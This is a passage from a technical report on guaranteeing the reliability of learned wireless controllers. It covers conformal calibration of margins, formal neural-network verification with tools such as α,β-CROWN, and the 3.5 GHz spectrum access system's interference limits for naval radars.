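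These results are good evidence that weighting helps at targets of 80 to 90 per cent, but they don't cover 99.9 per cent. The guarantee weakens by the amount of error in the estimated weights. The theory also assumes that the same measurements always lead to the same range of outcomes, and that only the frequency of the measurements changes. A new building beside the antenna could break that assumption, because the same queue length and time of day would then call for more blocks. The interference test violated the assumption, and the method still worked.

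Simeone and colleagues use similar weighting after deployment to estimate what would have happened with a different scheduler. An operator tends to choose each scheduler for the conditions that suit it, so there is little data on how it performs in others. The weighting corrects for this imbalance. In their example, ordinary prediction intervals missed some of the queue lengths that the other scheduler would have produced.

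### Adjusting the margin during operation

An operator can also give up the assumption about live conditions and correct the margin as errors occur. Gibbs and Candès proposed this approach in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), and Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, write the update as

q ← q + η(e − α)

where q is the margin, η is a step size, and e is 1 if the last margin was too small and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and a step of 5 blocks, each failure adds 4.5 blocks to the margin and each success removes half a block. Nine successes cancel one failure, so the margin can hold steady only if one decision in ten fails.

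If the slice never needs more than B blocks above the forecast, the number of failures in T decisions differs from αT by at most (B + η)/η. For B = 50 and a step size η = 5, the difference is at most 11, so with α = 0.1 at most 1,011 of 10,000 decisions fail. The bound holds for any traffic within this limit, including traffic designed to defeat the rule.

*Guaranteed Dynamic Scheduling of Ultra-Reliable Low-Latency Traffic via Conformal Prediction* (Cohen, Park and colleagues, 2023) uses the same principle to reserve time slots for urgent packets. In each frame, a predictor assigns a probability to every possible pattern of arrivals. The scheduler selects the most likely patterns until their total probability reaches a target, and reserves enough slots to serve any of them in time. After the frame, it raises the target if an urgent packet missed its deadline and otherwise lowers it slightly.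 In the paper's illustration, a scheduler that uses an optimistic predictor without this correction serves 82 per cent of frames on time, short of the required 90. With the correction, the scheduler reaches 90 per cent with any predictor, but a bad predictor leaves fewer slots for broadband users.

Simeone and colleagues apply online calibration to antenna beam selection. A base station tests a shortlist of beams before it transmits, and the calibration update lengthens the list when the loss in signal quality exceeds a set limit. A version that sets a different threshold for each situation met the same average limit over 10,000 steps with shorter lists.

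These guarantees need two things that a crane slice may not provide. First, the largest margin must work every time. It does in Cohen and colleagues' model, where reserving every slot serves every packet, but not when a ship blocks the antenna. Second, the controller must learn about its failures. Cohen and colleagues assume that devices report them, but a crane that has lost its link can't send a report, so the base station would have to count the messages that fail to arrive. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) points out that misses in rounds without feedback don't appear in the data, so calibration on the observed rounds cannot correct for them without a further assumption.

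### What a long-run rate permits

A controller that reserves the whole cell in nine intervals out of ten and nothing in the tenth would have a long-run success rate of exactly 90 per cent. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) makes the general objection that a correct long-run rate ensures neither reliable coverage at any given time nor useful prediction sets.

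The update rule limits bursts somewhat, because the margin stays within a fixed range. In any stretch of W decisions, the number of failures is at most αW plus the same 11. Over ten seconds (100 decisions), that allows 21 failures instead of 10, and all ten decisions in a single second may fail. A step of 25 blocks would cut the extra failures from 11 to 3, but each success would then remove 2.5 blocks and each failure would add 22.5, so the margin would keep swinging even in steady traffic.

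Gui and colleagues prove that some of this instability is unavoidable. If each of 10,000 decisions fails independently with a probability of 10 per cent, the number of failures will typically differ from 1,000 by about 30 through chance alone. A rule that tolerates deviations of that size can settle close to the right margin when conditions are stable, but one that enforces a much tighter count has to keep departing from the right margin to offset random variation.

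An operator may still want to limit the running total of failures to αt after every t decisions. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Liu, 2026) shows that at a 10 per cent failure rate, the first nine prediction sets must include every possible value, because even one failure would exceed the limit. The xApp would have to reserve the maximum for its first 999 decisions, or about 100 seconds, at 99.9 per cent reliability, and for 2 hours and 47 minutes at 99.999 per cent.

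After that, the extra size of the prediction sets shrinks per decision but never disappears, even for a controller that knows the exact probabilities. Liu measures the total extra size over T decisions. It grows like log T if the operator judges it at one date known in advance, like the cube root of T if its expected value has to stay low at every date, and like the square root of T if the operator judges it at the worst date, picked in hindsight. For a million decisions, these are roughly 14, 100 and 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

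Even this strict budget permits bursts of failures, since unused failures carry over. After ten hours without a failure at 99.9 per cent, the budget would allow 360 failures in a row, leaving the cranes without proper service for 36 seconds. Liu notes that the constraint does not guarantee coverage over a rolling window.

### What an average over cases hides

The guarantees for predictions before deployment are also averages, over cases instead of time. If storms make up 5 per cent of the calibration data, a margin that fails in every storm and in about 5 per cent of other cases still meets a 90 per cent target. An operator would prefer a guarantee for each situation, but Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Hoc Conformal Prediction for Reliable Wireless Communications*, note that such guarantees are generally impossible without further assumptions.

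Forecasts over several steps have a similar gap. If each of ten steps has a 90 per cent chance of staying within its margin and the steps are independent, all ten stay within their margins only 35 per cent of the time. *TRACE-CRC* (Rezaei, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole sequence of future channel states as one case, counts it as a failure if any step falls outside its margin, and uses learn-then-test to choose the margins. On simulated channels, 93.3 per cent of sequences stayed within their margins at every step, against a target of 90, and the margins were much smaller than those of methods that correct each step separately.

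The method requires exchangeability only between sequences, so consecutive moments within a sequence may depend on each other. However, each sequence counts as only one sample, so the operator would need at least 99,999 separate sequences for 99.999 per cent reliability.

A single target also does not limit how bad the failures can be. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Risk-Averse Decision Making with Multi-Level Reliability Guarantees*, show two policies that guarantee the same data rate in 80 per cent of conditions but very different rates in 98 per cent. They propose certifying several levels at once, so that a customer might get a high rate in 85 per cent of conditions and a lower one in 99 per cent. In their example, a transmitter divides its power between a slow link that always works and a fast one that is blocked 10 to 20 per cent of the time. Raising the reliability of the second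 guarantee from 85 to 99 per cent lowered both guaranteed rates, because the same division of power has to meet both guarantees. The calculation uses known channel statistics, and they leave a version that works from limited data to future research.

### Starting from the budget

Sometimes the operator knows how many blocks are free and needs to know the risk of using only those. Su and colleagues reverse the usual order for such cases. They make the prediction set as large as the budget allows, then estimate the probability that it misses the truth:

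risk = (s₁ + … + s_N + q) / ((N + 1)q)

Here the s values are the scores of the true outcomes in N calibration cases. An outcome scores higher if the model considered it less likely. The threshold q is the score at which the budget runs out. With 999 cases and an average score of 0.5, a threshold of 5 gives a risk of 10 per cent. If the situation is harder to predict, so that the same budget reaches only a threshold of 2, the risk is 25 per cent.

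The risk estimate can be too low in a particular case, but it has a guarantee on average. If a miss scores 1 divided by the reported risk and a success scores 0, the mean score over many cases is at most 1. A miss at a reported risk of 1 per cent therefore counts ten times as much as one at 10 per cent.

Su and colleagues tested the estimate on a simulated Wi-Fi receiver that must find which of four frequency channels suffers interference but can treat only some of them. They also tested it on locating a user and on choosing which of eight beams to try. The conformal estimates met the guarantee in all three tasks. The model's own confidence often understated the risk, most severely in the location task, where it put the risk near zero for many of the actual misses. Conformal estimates can also overstate the risk, and in the beam task the basic formula did so by enough to make it the least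 accurate method.

For average budgets, Su and colleagues use a different estimate that holds with a chosen confidence. Its simplest version adds a fixed allowance to the observed failure rate. With 1,000 cases and 90 per cent confidence, the allowance is 3.9 percentage points, so the reported risk is 3.9 per cent even when no failures are observed. They use a sharper version, but a crane slice with a 99.9 per cent target would still need far more data.

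If the reported risk for the next interval is too high with the free blocks alone, an operator could have the xApp take blocks back from broadband users or hand the slice to a fallback controller before any command is late.

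## Proving properties of a neural network controller

A calibrated margin limits how often a controller fails, but it cannot rule out a failure on the next decision. For some properties, an operator can get a stronger guarantee that covers every input in a chosen range, including untested ones. This is possible because a trained neural network is a fixed formula made of multiplications, additions and a few simple functions, which a program called a verifier can analyze directly.

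### What a verifier takes in and returns

An engineer gives the verifier the trained network, a region of inputs, a property that the output should have, and a time limit. For a power controller, the region might be every possible set of user positions in a cell, and the property might be that power never exceeds a cap. The verifier then looks for an input in the region that breaks the property. α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, gives one of three answers, according to *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026):

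- "True" means that no input in the region breaks the property. This is a proof.
- "False" means that some input does. Verifiers normally return it as a counterexample, which engineers can run through the network themselves.
- "Unknown" means that time ran out or the method was too imprecise to decide. It is not evidence either way.

Verifiers are more useful for rules that connect a network's inputs to its outputs than for a plain power cap, which the last layer can enforce. The port, for instance, might want proof that its crane slice gets at least 30 blocks whenever more than 20 packets are waiting, whatever the other slices are doing.

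In Open RAN research, "verification" can also mean monitoring. In *On AI Verification in Open RAN* (2025), a slicing agent chooses block quotas and scheduling rules every 250 milliseconds, and a second xApp checks its behaviour with an explainable model. This check covers only the situations that arise while it runs, unlike a proof, which covers a whole region of inputs before deployment.

### Bounds and splitting

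Suppose a very small controller sets transmit power with the formula

p = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The input x runs from 0 to 1 and might be a user's distance from the mast as a share of the cell's radius. The power rises with distance up to x = 0.5 and then stays level. The engineer wants proof that p never exceeds 0.6.

The quickest method is interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of each neuron in turn. The first ReLU lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so their difference, p, lies between −0.5 and 1. This range contains every value p can take, but it is too wide to prove the cap. The method treats the neurons as independent even though both depend on the same x, and the first cannot be 1 while the second is 0.

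Splitting the region at x = 0.5 solves the problem because each ReLU is linear on either side. Below 0.5, the second ReLU is 0, so p = x, which is at most 0.5. Above 0.5, it is x − 0.5, so p = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Therefore p never exceeds 0.5, and the cap holds. With a cap of 0.4, the verifier would have found a counterexample such as x = 0.45.

Verifiers can often avoid splitting by keeping each neuron's dependence on the input. On this region the second ReLU is never below α(x − 0.5), for any slope α between 0 and 1. Substituting that line for the ReLU gives

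p ≤ x − α(x − 0.5)

The right-hand side is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1 − α/2. A slope of α = 0 gives a bound of 1, which is no better than the intervals. A slope of α = 1 gives 0.5, which proves the cap in one pass. α-CROWN, one of the methods inside α,β-CROWN, searches for good slopes by gradient descent.

In a larger network the slack from each neuron accumulates, and even the best slopes may leave the bound too loose. The verifier then has to split the problem, usually on whether a particular ReLU is on or off, and compute new bounds for each part. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that the verifier repeats this until it reaches an answer or runs out of time. A network with 32 ReLUs has up to 4.3 billion on-off combinations. Good bounds eliminate most of them in large groups, and a graphics processor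 can bound thousands of the remaining parts at once.

### How far the tools reach

Verifier developers compare their tools in an annual competition, most recently in July 2026. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150. α,β-CROWN won, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples in the main track, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The test problems included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of its properties allowed only a single pixel to vary. Radio resource controllers are usually much smaller, with a few dozen inputs.

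Verifiers are software and have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Vibecheck, the runner-up, gave none, although its developers describe it as "vibe-coded" (written by AI to their instructions). An operator relying on a proof should therefore run a second, independent verifier. Ladner and colleagues want the competition to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

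Rounding is a subtler problem, because most verifiers model the network with exact numbers while the deployed network calculates with limited precision. The small controller above has a maximum of exactly 0.5, so a cap of 0.6 leaves ample room for rounding, but a cap of 0.5 would leave none. The organisers had to standardise the software version and hardware used to check counterexamples, because results very close to a limit can change with either.

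### Which network controllers have proofs

Researchers first applied these tools to networking with controllers for internet traffic. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented whiRL 2.0 and tested it on a video streamer, a scheduler for computing jobs and Aurora, a congestion controller that decides how fast a sender should transmit based on packet loss and delay after its last ten decisions. A natural requirement is that Aurora should not slow down when there is no loss and almost no delay. The team chose such systems because their neural networks are small and each input has a clear meaning, so engineers can write down what the controller should do. An earlier version of the tool could find violations but could prove important properties only under very strong assumptions, such as that the system stops after a few steps.

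CMARS, the slicing controller with one agent per slice, is closer to the port's case. Zangooei, Tahmasbi Arashloo and Boutaba (2023), in *Towards Verifying Monotonicity and Robustness Properties for Domain-Specific DRL Algorithms*, checked a CMARS network with 19 inputs, one layer of 32 neurons and a choice of up to 30 blocks. They gave the solver two copies of the network, with the second copy's inputs shifted slightly, and compared the two allocations. Three properties were at stake:

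| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If a slice's signal gets worse, it gets at least as many blocks | Proved |
| If other slices need less, it gets at least as many blocks | Counterexample, in a situation missing from the training data |
| Tiny changes in the inputs cause only small changes in the allocation | Counterexample |

Small changes to inputs can cause errors in learned radio controllers. Here, a shift of 0.0001 in inputs scaled from 0 to 1 changed the allocation by 16 of the 30 blocks.

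The proof guarantees that a crane slice doesn't lose blocks when a ship weakens its signal, but it doesn't guarantee that the slice has enough blocks. It also assumes that the controller always takes its highest-scoring action, so it doesn't apply if the operator deploys a policy that still draws actions at random, as in training.

Running time was the main obstacle. A check took 0.87 seconds for a network with two layers of 32 neurons and 15 possible actions, but hours for networks with larger layers. Zangooei and colleagues had to use a general-purpose optimiser because the specialised verifiers had no convenient way to compare two chosen actions. The input format introduced at the 2026 competition partly removes this limitation, since it can describe properties that involve several networks or several runs of one network.

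Le, Duong and colleagues' *Formal Verification for Deep Learning-based Power Control in Massive MIMO* (2026) came next, verifying a power-control policy for base stations with very many antennas. In their later *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), they cite this work and describe the wireless proofs up to then as covering a single decision or quantity under one source of noise.

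*Deep Learning Power Allocation in Massive MIMO* (Sanguinetti, Zappone and Debbah, 2018) describes a neural network that takes the users' positions and outputs the powers that a slower optimisation method would choose. A verifier could check whether any set of positions leads such a network to exceed the power budget or to leave a user with almost no power. A promised data rate is harder to check because it also depends on the SINR, but the engineer can add the SINR formula to the network as extra layers and verify the combination. One of the competition's test problems does this for an electricity grid. Its first part predicts generator settings, and its second computes how far they break the grid's limits.

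Le and colleagues most recently proved properties of learned transmission coding, in which one neural network turns an image into radio symbols and another turns the received symbols back into an image. They bounded the receiving network's worst-case average pixel error, on a scale from 0 to 1, over a range of noise and also over a range of phase error, the signal rotation that remains after the receiver corrects for the channel. For their largest network, with about 143,000 parameters, the first bounds were above 1 and so ruled out no possible error.

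Two changes made the proofs work. The first was to retrain the network with a penalty on its sensitivity, the most its output can change for a given change in input. This cut the estimated sensitivity from 215.6 to 25.5 and the bound to 0.08 on a very clean channel, but lowered image quality by about 2 decibels. The second was to treat the phase rotation as a single input. All 256 symbols in a transmission rotate by the same angle, but giving each symbol its own range lets them rotate independently, which never happens. Using one shared angle raised the number of proved cases from 19 to 192 out of 350 at the widest phase error tested, while plain interval bounds proved none. Each check took about a tenth of a second on one graphics card.

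Both changes could help with slicing. Engineers can train a controller so that its allocation changes gradually with its inputs, and leave impossible input combinations, such as an empty queue with a long waiting time, out of the region.

### What a proof covers

A proof applies to one network, on the inputs in the stated region. If the engineer assumed that the crane slice never has more than 200 packets waiting, the proof does not cover a queue of 201. A simple check during operation can compare each input with the region and hand control to a fallback when one falls outside.

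The controller's measurements may also be wrong. Suppose the proof guarantees that the controller allocates at least 30 blocks whenever the reported queue exceeds 20 packets. If the report is late and still shows 5 packets when 40 are waiting, the controller can allocate 10 blocks without contradicting the proof.

The same applies to the radio channel. In the earlier example with the naval radar, two base stations stay within the interference limit of 0.03 if neither transmits above a power of 0.25. If the true gains are 20 per cent higher than the estimates, the interference can reach 0.036 even though the proof that both stations respect the cap is still correct. To allow for that error, the engineer would have to prove that both stations respect a lower cap of about 0.208.

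Le and colleagues tested their bounds on a real radio link between two small transceivers. They measured the link's noise and phase error, computed the bound for those conditions, and then sent ten images 30 times each. The largest error was 0.082, below the bound of 0.128. They note that the guarantee holds only while the link stays within the measured conditions, and suggest that the receiver compute a new bound whenever its channel estimate changes. Computing a bound takes a tenth of a second, which is fast enough on a slowly changing link but would take up the whole interval of an xApp that decides every 100 milliseconds.

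Even on an unchanged link, the region may leave out much of the noise. Noise has no strict maximum, so the region needs a cutoff, and Le and colleagues give three standard deviations as an example. That covers the noise on any one value 99.7 per cent of the time. But a transmission of 256 symbols has 512 values, and the noise on all of them stays within that range only about 25 per cent of the time. Covering all 512 in 99.9 per cent of transmissions would take a region of about 4.8 standard deviations, and proofs are harder to find over a larger region. The phase limit in the radio test was the 99th percentile of the measurements, so about one measurement in a hundred exceeded it. The test results suggest that small excursions did no harm, but the proof doesn't cover them.

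### Properties over many steps

Delay matters to the port, and it depends on a series of decisions. Each allocation changes the queue, which becomes an input to the next decision, along with new arrivals and a changed channel. The verifier therefore needs both the controller and a model of how the network responds.

Sometimes a short argument can bridge the gap. Suppose a controller beside the base station acts every millisecond, and no more than 12 crane packets arrive in that time. A verifier proves two rules about single decisions:

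- If 20 or more packets are waiting, the controller allocates enough blocks to send 12.
- If any packets are waiting, it allocates enough to send four, or all of them if there are fewer.

A queue of 19 can then grow to at most 19 + 12 − 4 = 27 packets. When the queue holds 20 or more packets, at least as many leave as arrive, so a queue that starts at 27 or fewer never exceeds 27. With four or more packets sent each millisecond, each packet leaves within 8 milliseconds of arriving, inside the port's limit of 10.

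Both rules are necessary. Without the rule about small queues, the controller could leave 19 packets waiting indefinitely and still keep the queue within its bound. Amir, Schapira and Katz call a requirement that something bad never happens a safety property, and a requirement that something good eventually happens a liveness property.

The argument also depends on assumptions that no verifier can check from the network's weights. It fails if 30 packets arrive in a burst, or if a ship halves what each block can carry. The operator can estimate statistically how often such conditions occur, but the final guarantee is then a probability again. The limit of 27 also fails if reports are three milliseconds old, because up to 36 more packets can arrive before the controller reacts to the twentieth.

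When no such one-step argument works, the verifier has to follow the controller through several decisions. Bounded model checking starts from the allowed initial states and searches every sequence of up to k steps for a violation. This can find faults but cannot show that step k + 1 is safe. whiRL 2.0 adds k-induction, which considers sequences of k steps starting from any state. If none of them can end in a violation, the property holds however long the system runs. If one can, the violation may not be real, because the sequence may start in a state that the system never reaches. The user then has to try a larger k or supply a proven fact that rules the state out.

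Each extra time step adds another copy of the neural network to the problem. Verifying a 32-neuron controller over ten steps means reasoning about 320 neurons at once, along with ten rounds of arrivals and channel changes, and the bounds get looser with each round. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) note in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that many earlier methods for verifying a controller together with the system it controls either assumed a particular structure or scaled poorly.

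Replacing the physical system with a small neural network trained to imitate it can make the problem easier. The 2026 competition included a test problem of this kind for a quadrotor. An operator could do the same with queues and radio conditions, but the proof would then apply only to the imitation. Learned imitations can be inaccurate even when compared with a simulated cell, as SafeSlice's latency model shows with its typical error of 4.42 milliseconds.

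### After retraining

Retraining changes a network's weights, so the old proof doesn't apply to the new network. If a controller keeps learning in operation, as DORA does, its proof stops applying at the first update. The same happens when engineers retrain a controller on its counterexamples, as Zangooei and colleagues suggest for failed properties. The new version may fix the old fault but break a property that used to hold.

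A new version of a controller may not behave like the old one, even if the task and data are the same. In *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023) trained 16 networks to balance a pole on a moving cart, varying only the random seed. All 16 did well under the training conditions, but 11 did poorly or only moderately well on a much longer platform.

Researchers have also used a verifier to find the largest difference between two networks' outputs over a region of inputs. An operator could use this to extend a proof to a new version of a controller. If the old power controller never exceeds 0.5 and the new one never differs from it by more than 0.05, the new one never exceeds 0.55 and so respects the cap of 0.6. If the difference can be as large as 0.2, the comparison doesn't show whether the new one respects the cap, and the verifier has to check the new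 network from scratch. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) builds on research into such comparisons and into reusing parts of an earlier proof.

Another option is to make the proof part of training. *Canopy* (2024) does this for Orca, a learned congestion controller. During training, a verifier computes which sending decisions the controller could make over ranges of network conditions, and the training program uses the result to steer the controller towards the required properties. The finished controller is certified for large parts of the input space, but not all of it. For the rest, or while a verifier is still checking a new version, the operator can keep using the last proven controller.

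## Interference limits in shared spectrum

An operator can prove that its own controller respects a power cap, but an interference limit applies to the combined interference from all base stations, including those of other operators. In the earlier example, checking the limit at a naval radar required knowing the power of two stations. A real coast may have thousands, belonging to many operators. For the 3.5 GHz band, the United States uses an automated service called a spectrum access system (SAS), which calculates the total and controls whether each station may transmit, on which frequencies and at what power. This is the most complete working example of an interference limit enforced from outside the transmitter.

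### Three tiers of users

The rules for the band, which runs from 3550 to 3700 MHz, are in *Citizens Broadband Radio Service* (2015), a part of the US Code of Federal Regulations. In the version in force in June 2026, they rank users in three tiers:

- Incumbents have prior rights. They include naval radars, some satellite earth stations and some older wireless broadband networks.
- Priority access licensees hold a 10 MHz channel in one county for ten years. A county has at most seven of these licences.
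- General authorized access users can transmit on whatever the other two tiers leave free, without buying a licence. They must accept interference from both tiers and have no protection from one another.

Every base station in the two lower tiers must register with an SAS before it transmits. It reports its position to within 50 metres horizontally and 3 metres vertically, along with details such as antenna height. The most powerful outdoor stations may radiate up to 47 dBm (50 watts) per 10 MHz.

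The limits that protect the different users all apply to the total that arrives from many stations:

| Protected user | Limit on the total | Stations that count |
|---|---|---|
| Naval radar | 95th percentile of −144 dBm per 10 MHz | those on the radar's channel within a set distance |
| Satellite earth station | median of −129 dBm per MHz | those on the same frequencies within 150 km |
| Priority access licensee | average of −80 dBm per 10 MHz | those on the same channel |

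Earth stations and licensees' base stations stay in one place, so the SAS can plan around them. Ships move, and the SAS may not keep records of their positions beyond what it needs to operate. Instead, private companies run networks of coastal sensors, which the rules call environmental sensing capabilities, to detect radar signals. The sea is divided into dynamic protection areas. When a sensor detects a radar in one of them, the limit applies at every point in that area, wherever the ship is.

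The regulations only forbid "harmful interference" to federal users. *Spectrum Sharing at 3.5 GHz*, a summary by Caromi, Hale and colleagues of work at the US standards institute NIST, attributes the figure of −144 dBm (about four billionths of a billionth of a watt) to the Department of Defense.

### From a radar signal to a silent base station

The SAS does most of the work before any ship appears, because it would have little time to calculate a new allocation afterwards. For each channel it prepares a "move list" of the stations that must leave if a radar arrives. Purbasha, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *zkSAS*, set out the standard algorithm:

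1. Take one point in the protection area and find every station within a set distance that has permission to use the channel.
2. Predict how much power each station contributes at that point, and sort the stations from the smallest median contribution to the largest.
3. Starting with the smallest, keep as many stations as possible while the 95th percentile of their total stays within −144 dBm.
4. Put the remaining stations on the move list.
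5. Repeat this for every direction in which the radar's antenna might point, and for every other point in the area. A station that has to leave in any of these cases goes on the final list.

Once a sensor reports a radar, the SAS has 300 seconds to confirm that the listed stations have stopped or moved to a free channel. A station must obey an instruction from the SAS within 60 seconds, and the phones connected to it must follow within 10 seconds.

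Suppose three stations reach the radar with −150, −148 and −147 dBm. Decibels are logarithms, so the SAS has to convert them into ordinary power before it can add them:

| | dBm | 10⁻¹⁵ milliwatts |
|---|---|---|
| Station A | −150 | 1.00 |
| Station B | −148 | 1.58 |
| Station C | −147 | 2.00 |
| All three | −143.4 | 4.58 |
| Limit | −144 | 3.98 |

The total is just over the limit. A and B together come to −145.9 dBm, so they stay and C goes on the move list.

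Suspending A, the weakest of the three, would also have been enough, since B and C total −144.5 dBm. Removing the largest contributors first keeps the number of suspended stations low, but it doesn't account for what each station is used for. If C carried the port's crane commands and A served a car park, the cranes would still lose the channel.

### What the limit lets through

The example assumes a fixed contribution from each station, but signal loss on the way to the radar varies over time. NIST's reference model therefore simulates each path 2,000 times with different random losses and adds up the contributions each time. The total may exceed −144 dBm in up to 100 of these simulations. A single station whose signal reached the radar at −155 dBm in 96 per cent of simulations and at −140 dBm in the other 4 per cent would pass, even though −140 dBm is two and a half times the limit.

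The interference limit is a probabilistic constraint that may be exceeded with a probability of up to 5 per cent. The SAS checks it by predicting the interference at the ship rather than measuring it there.

The limit also doesn't hold while the stations are still shutting down. NIST researchers analysed two months of radar recordings each from San Diego and Norfolk, with a snapshot every ten minutes. Radar occupied the channel about 29 per cent of the time, and half of the occupied periods lasted 20 minutes or less. If an SAS took its full 300 seconds to respond, it would use up at least a quarter of each of these shorter periods.

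### How a spectrum access system gets certified

An SAS has to pass tests before it can run commercially. The SAS industry developed the test harness, which simulates base stations, radar sensors and other SASs. Reference models calculate the interference independently to check whether the tested system protects radars and licensees. NIST wrote the reference model for radars, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which manages federal spectrum, carried out the certification tests.

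The reference model uses random draws, so two correct programs can produce slightly different move lists, and the test includes a margin to allow for this. NIST simulated 22,000 stations around San Diego and calculated 100 independent move lists to find out how large the margin should be. A margin of 1.5 dB, or about 41 per cent in power, was enough in that case.

SAS companies may use their own algorithms to allocate channels, but Purbasha and colleagues note that the results should be "substantively similar" to those of the standard one, the Iterative Allocation Process. That process checks each request in turn against the total interference at the protected users. Similar results matter because stations managed by different SASs add to the same total. If two SASs each filled the whole limit at an earth station, the total would be twice what the rules allow. The SASs share their station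 data and coordinate every night, but this only works if they all divide the limit in roughly the same way.

### A less cautious prediction

In *Promoting Investment in the 3550-3700 MHz Band* (June 2024), NTIA asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates commercial spectrum, to allow three changes to the interference model. The limit of −144 dBm stayed the same.

- The old model assumed that stations transmit at full power all the time. The new one assumes that they transmit 80 per cent of the time and carry 20 per cent of their full load. Multiplying the two gives 16 per cent of full power, a reduction of 8 dB.
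- The SAS may use the median loss on each path, in place of the random draws.
- For low antennas at least 250 metres from the protection area, the SAS may count the typical loss caused by buildings and trees.

With the first change alone, the three stations in the example would total −151.4 dBm instead of −143.4, and all could stay on the air. In a simulation of a protection area off Norfolk, McGillivray, Nguyen and Schumann (2024, *NASCTN CBRS Sharing Ecosystem Assessment*) found that the distance within which high-power stations count fell from 368 to 80 kilometres. NTIA expected the number of people living where radars never interrupt service to rise from 168 million to about 240 million.

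The change reduces the old model's safety margin. When the model uses the median loss, the signal on any one path is stronger than predicted about half the time. These errors partly cancel out when many stations contribute, but less so when the same weather carries all their signals unusually far. NTIA justified the change by the greater confidence gained from experience, and asked that SAS companies first pass acceptance tests outside the live system. The FCC supported the change and asked the companies to demonstrate that they could apply it, according to RCR Wireless' *CBRS sharing system to be tweaked, enable more uninterrupted spectrum access*. NTIA also noted that stations still must not cause harmful interference, whatever the model predicts.

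### What sensors can measure

NASCTN, a group of US agencies, is measuring actual emissions near Norfolk and San Diego to learn how quickly the band clears when a radar arrives and whether background emissions grow over the years. By September 2024 it had six sensors running, including one in Colorado for comparison.

McGillivray and colleagues compared early measurements from a university tower in Virginia and a museum ship in San Diego with the old and new models' predictions for those sites. The measurements differed from the predictions, and the researchers list several possible reasons. The model doesn't account for a station's actual power, whether it is switched on or where its antenna points. A single nearby station can dominate what a sensor picks up. The location data from the SAS companies was also deliberately blurred. They add that the calculated power is a protection criterion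 and was never meant to predict a measurement. Their draft briefing has no final results on whether the sharing rules protect the radars.

Even a finished study could not check the limit directly with these sensors. Their own noise is about −98 dBm per 10 MHz, so they could not detect a total of −144 dBm, even with the 20 dB gain of their best directional antennas. They can show that stations stopped transmitting, but the claim that the total at the radar stayed within the limit still depends on the propagation model.

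### Where a learned allocator fits

An SAS company could use a trained model to allocate channels. It would be safest for the model to propose an allocation and for the standard calculation to check the total interference before the SAS grants anything. A bad proposal would waste some computing time but cause no extra interference. If the model predicted the interference itself, its errors would directly affect the radar's protection. In either case, the requirement for similar results limits how much a cleverer allocation could gain, and neither certification nor a proof would cover an allocator that kept learning.

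The SAS makes the problem easier for an operator's own learned controller because it replaces an implicit constraint, interference at the radar, with an explicit one, a maximum power on certain channels. The neural network's last layer can enforce that maximum, so the base station doesn't have to work out a safe power from a calibrated forecast, as an unlicensed device does. The order to stop should bypass the controller, since an xApp that decides every 100 milliseconds would otherwise make 600 decisions before the 60-second deadline.

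The operator still has some choices that suit learning. If station C had requested a third less power, the total in the example would have been 3.91 units, just inside the limit, and all three stations could have kept transmitting. A controller could weigh the coverage C gains from full power against losing the channel whenever a radar appears. A port whose cranes depend on C would also want spare capacity in another band.

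The 2024 model assumes that stations carry 20 per cent of their full load, but learned slicing controllers are meant to fill idle resource blocks. If they raised the load to 60 per cent on every station included in the total, the average power would be three times what the model assumes. A total calculated as −144 dBm would then be about −139 dBm, even if every station obeyed its power cap and every SAS followed the approved model. The operator's own constraints would not reveal the problem, so NTIA or the FCC would have to notice the higher load and revise the assumption.

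### The band in late 2026

The rules may change again. Neenan (2026) reports in *Citizens Broadband Radio Users Depend on Free Tier, New America Says* that supporters of the current arrangement feared in October that higher power limits or an auction would disrupt existing users. Higher power would increase each station's interference at the radar, so an SAS would have to put more stations on its move lists to meet the same limit.

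The number of companies running the system is also shrinking. Google will stop running its SAS on 10 June 2027 (Neenan, 2026, *CBRS Users Should Plan Early for a Spectrum Manager Switch, Federated Says*). Federated Wireless already had about 85 per cent of the market in June 2026, and warns that a rush of late transfers from Google could interrupt service. A station can't transmit without an SAS, so an operator that uses the band to meet a service-level agreement also depends on the company that runs its SAS.

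### Learned radar detectors

If the sensors miss a radar, the SAS does not use its move list to protect it. If they raise a false alarm, or pick up a ship outside the protection area, stations lose their channel unnecessarily. Detection is difficult because the sensors must find the radar among mobile signals and strong emissions from radars in the neighbouring band.

NIST researchers tested 13 methods for detecting one naval radar in their recordings, including eight deep neural networks and two conventional signal detectors. A small three-layer network offered the best balance between accuracy and the amount of computation required. A conventional detector compares the signal with a known radar pulse, so it works less well when the pulse or the interference is only partly known.

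In *Design and Evaluation of Next-Generation Cellular Networks*, Villa (2025) connected a neural network detector directly to a base station and tested it on the Colosseum emulator, in a scenario modelled on Waikiki Beach with a ship offshore. The base station shut down when the neural network detected a radar and resumed once the radar had gone.

Such a shutdown could take far less than five minutes, but it would happen regardless of how much interference the station adds at the radar. A station like A in the example would shut down for no benefit. A detector that checked once a second and gave a false alarm once in 1,000 checks would also shut the station down about 86 times a day.

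### Stopping the device that interferes

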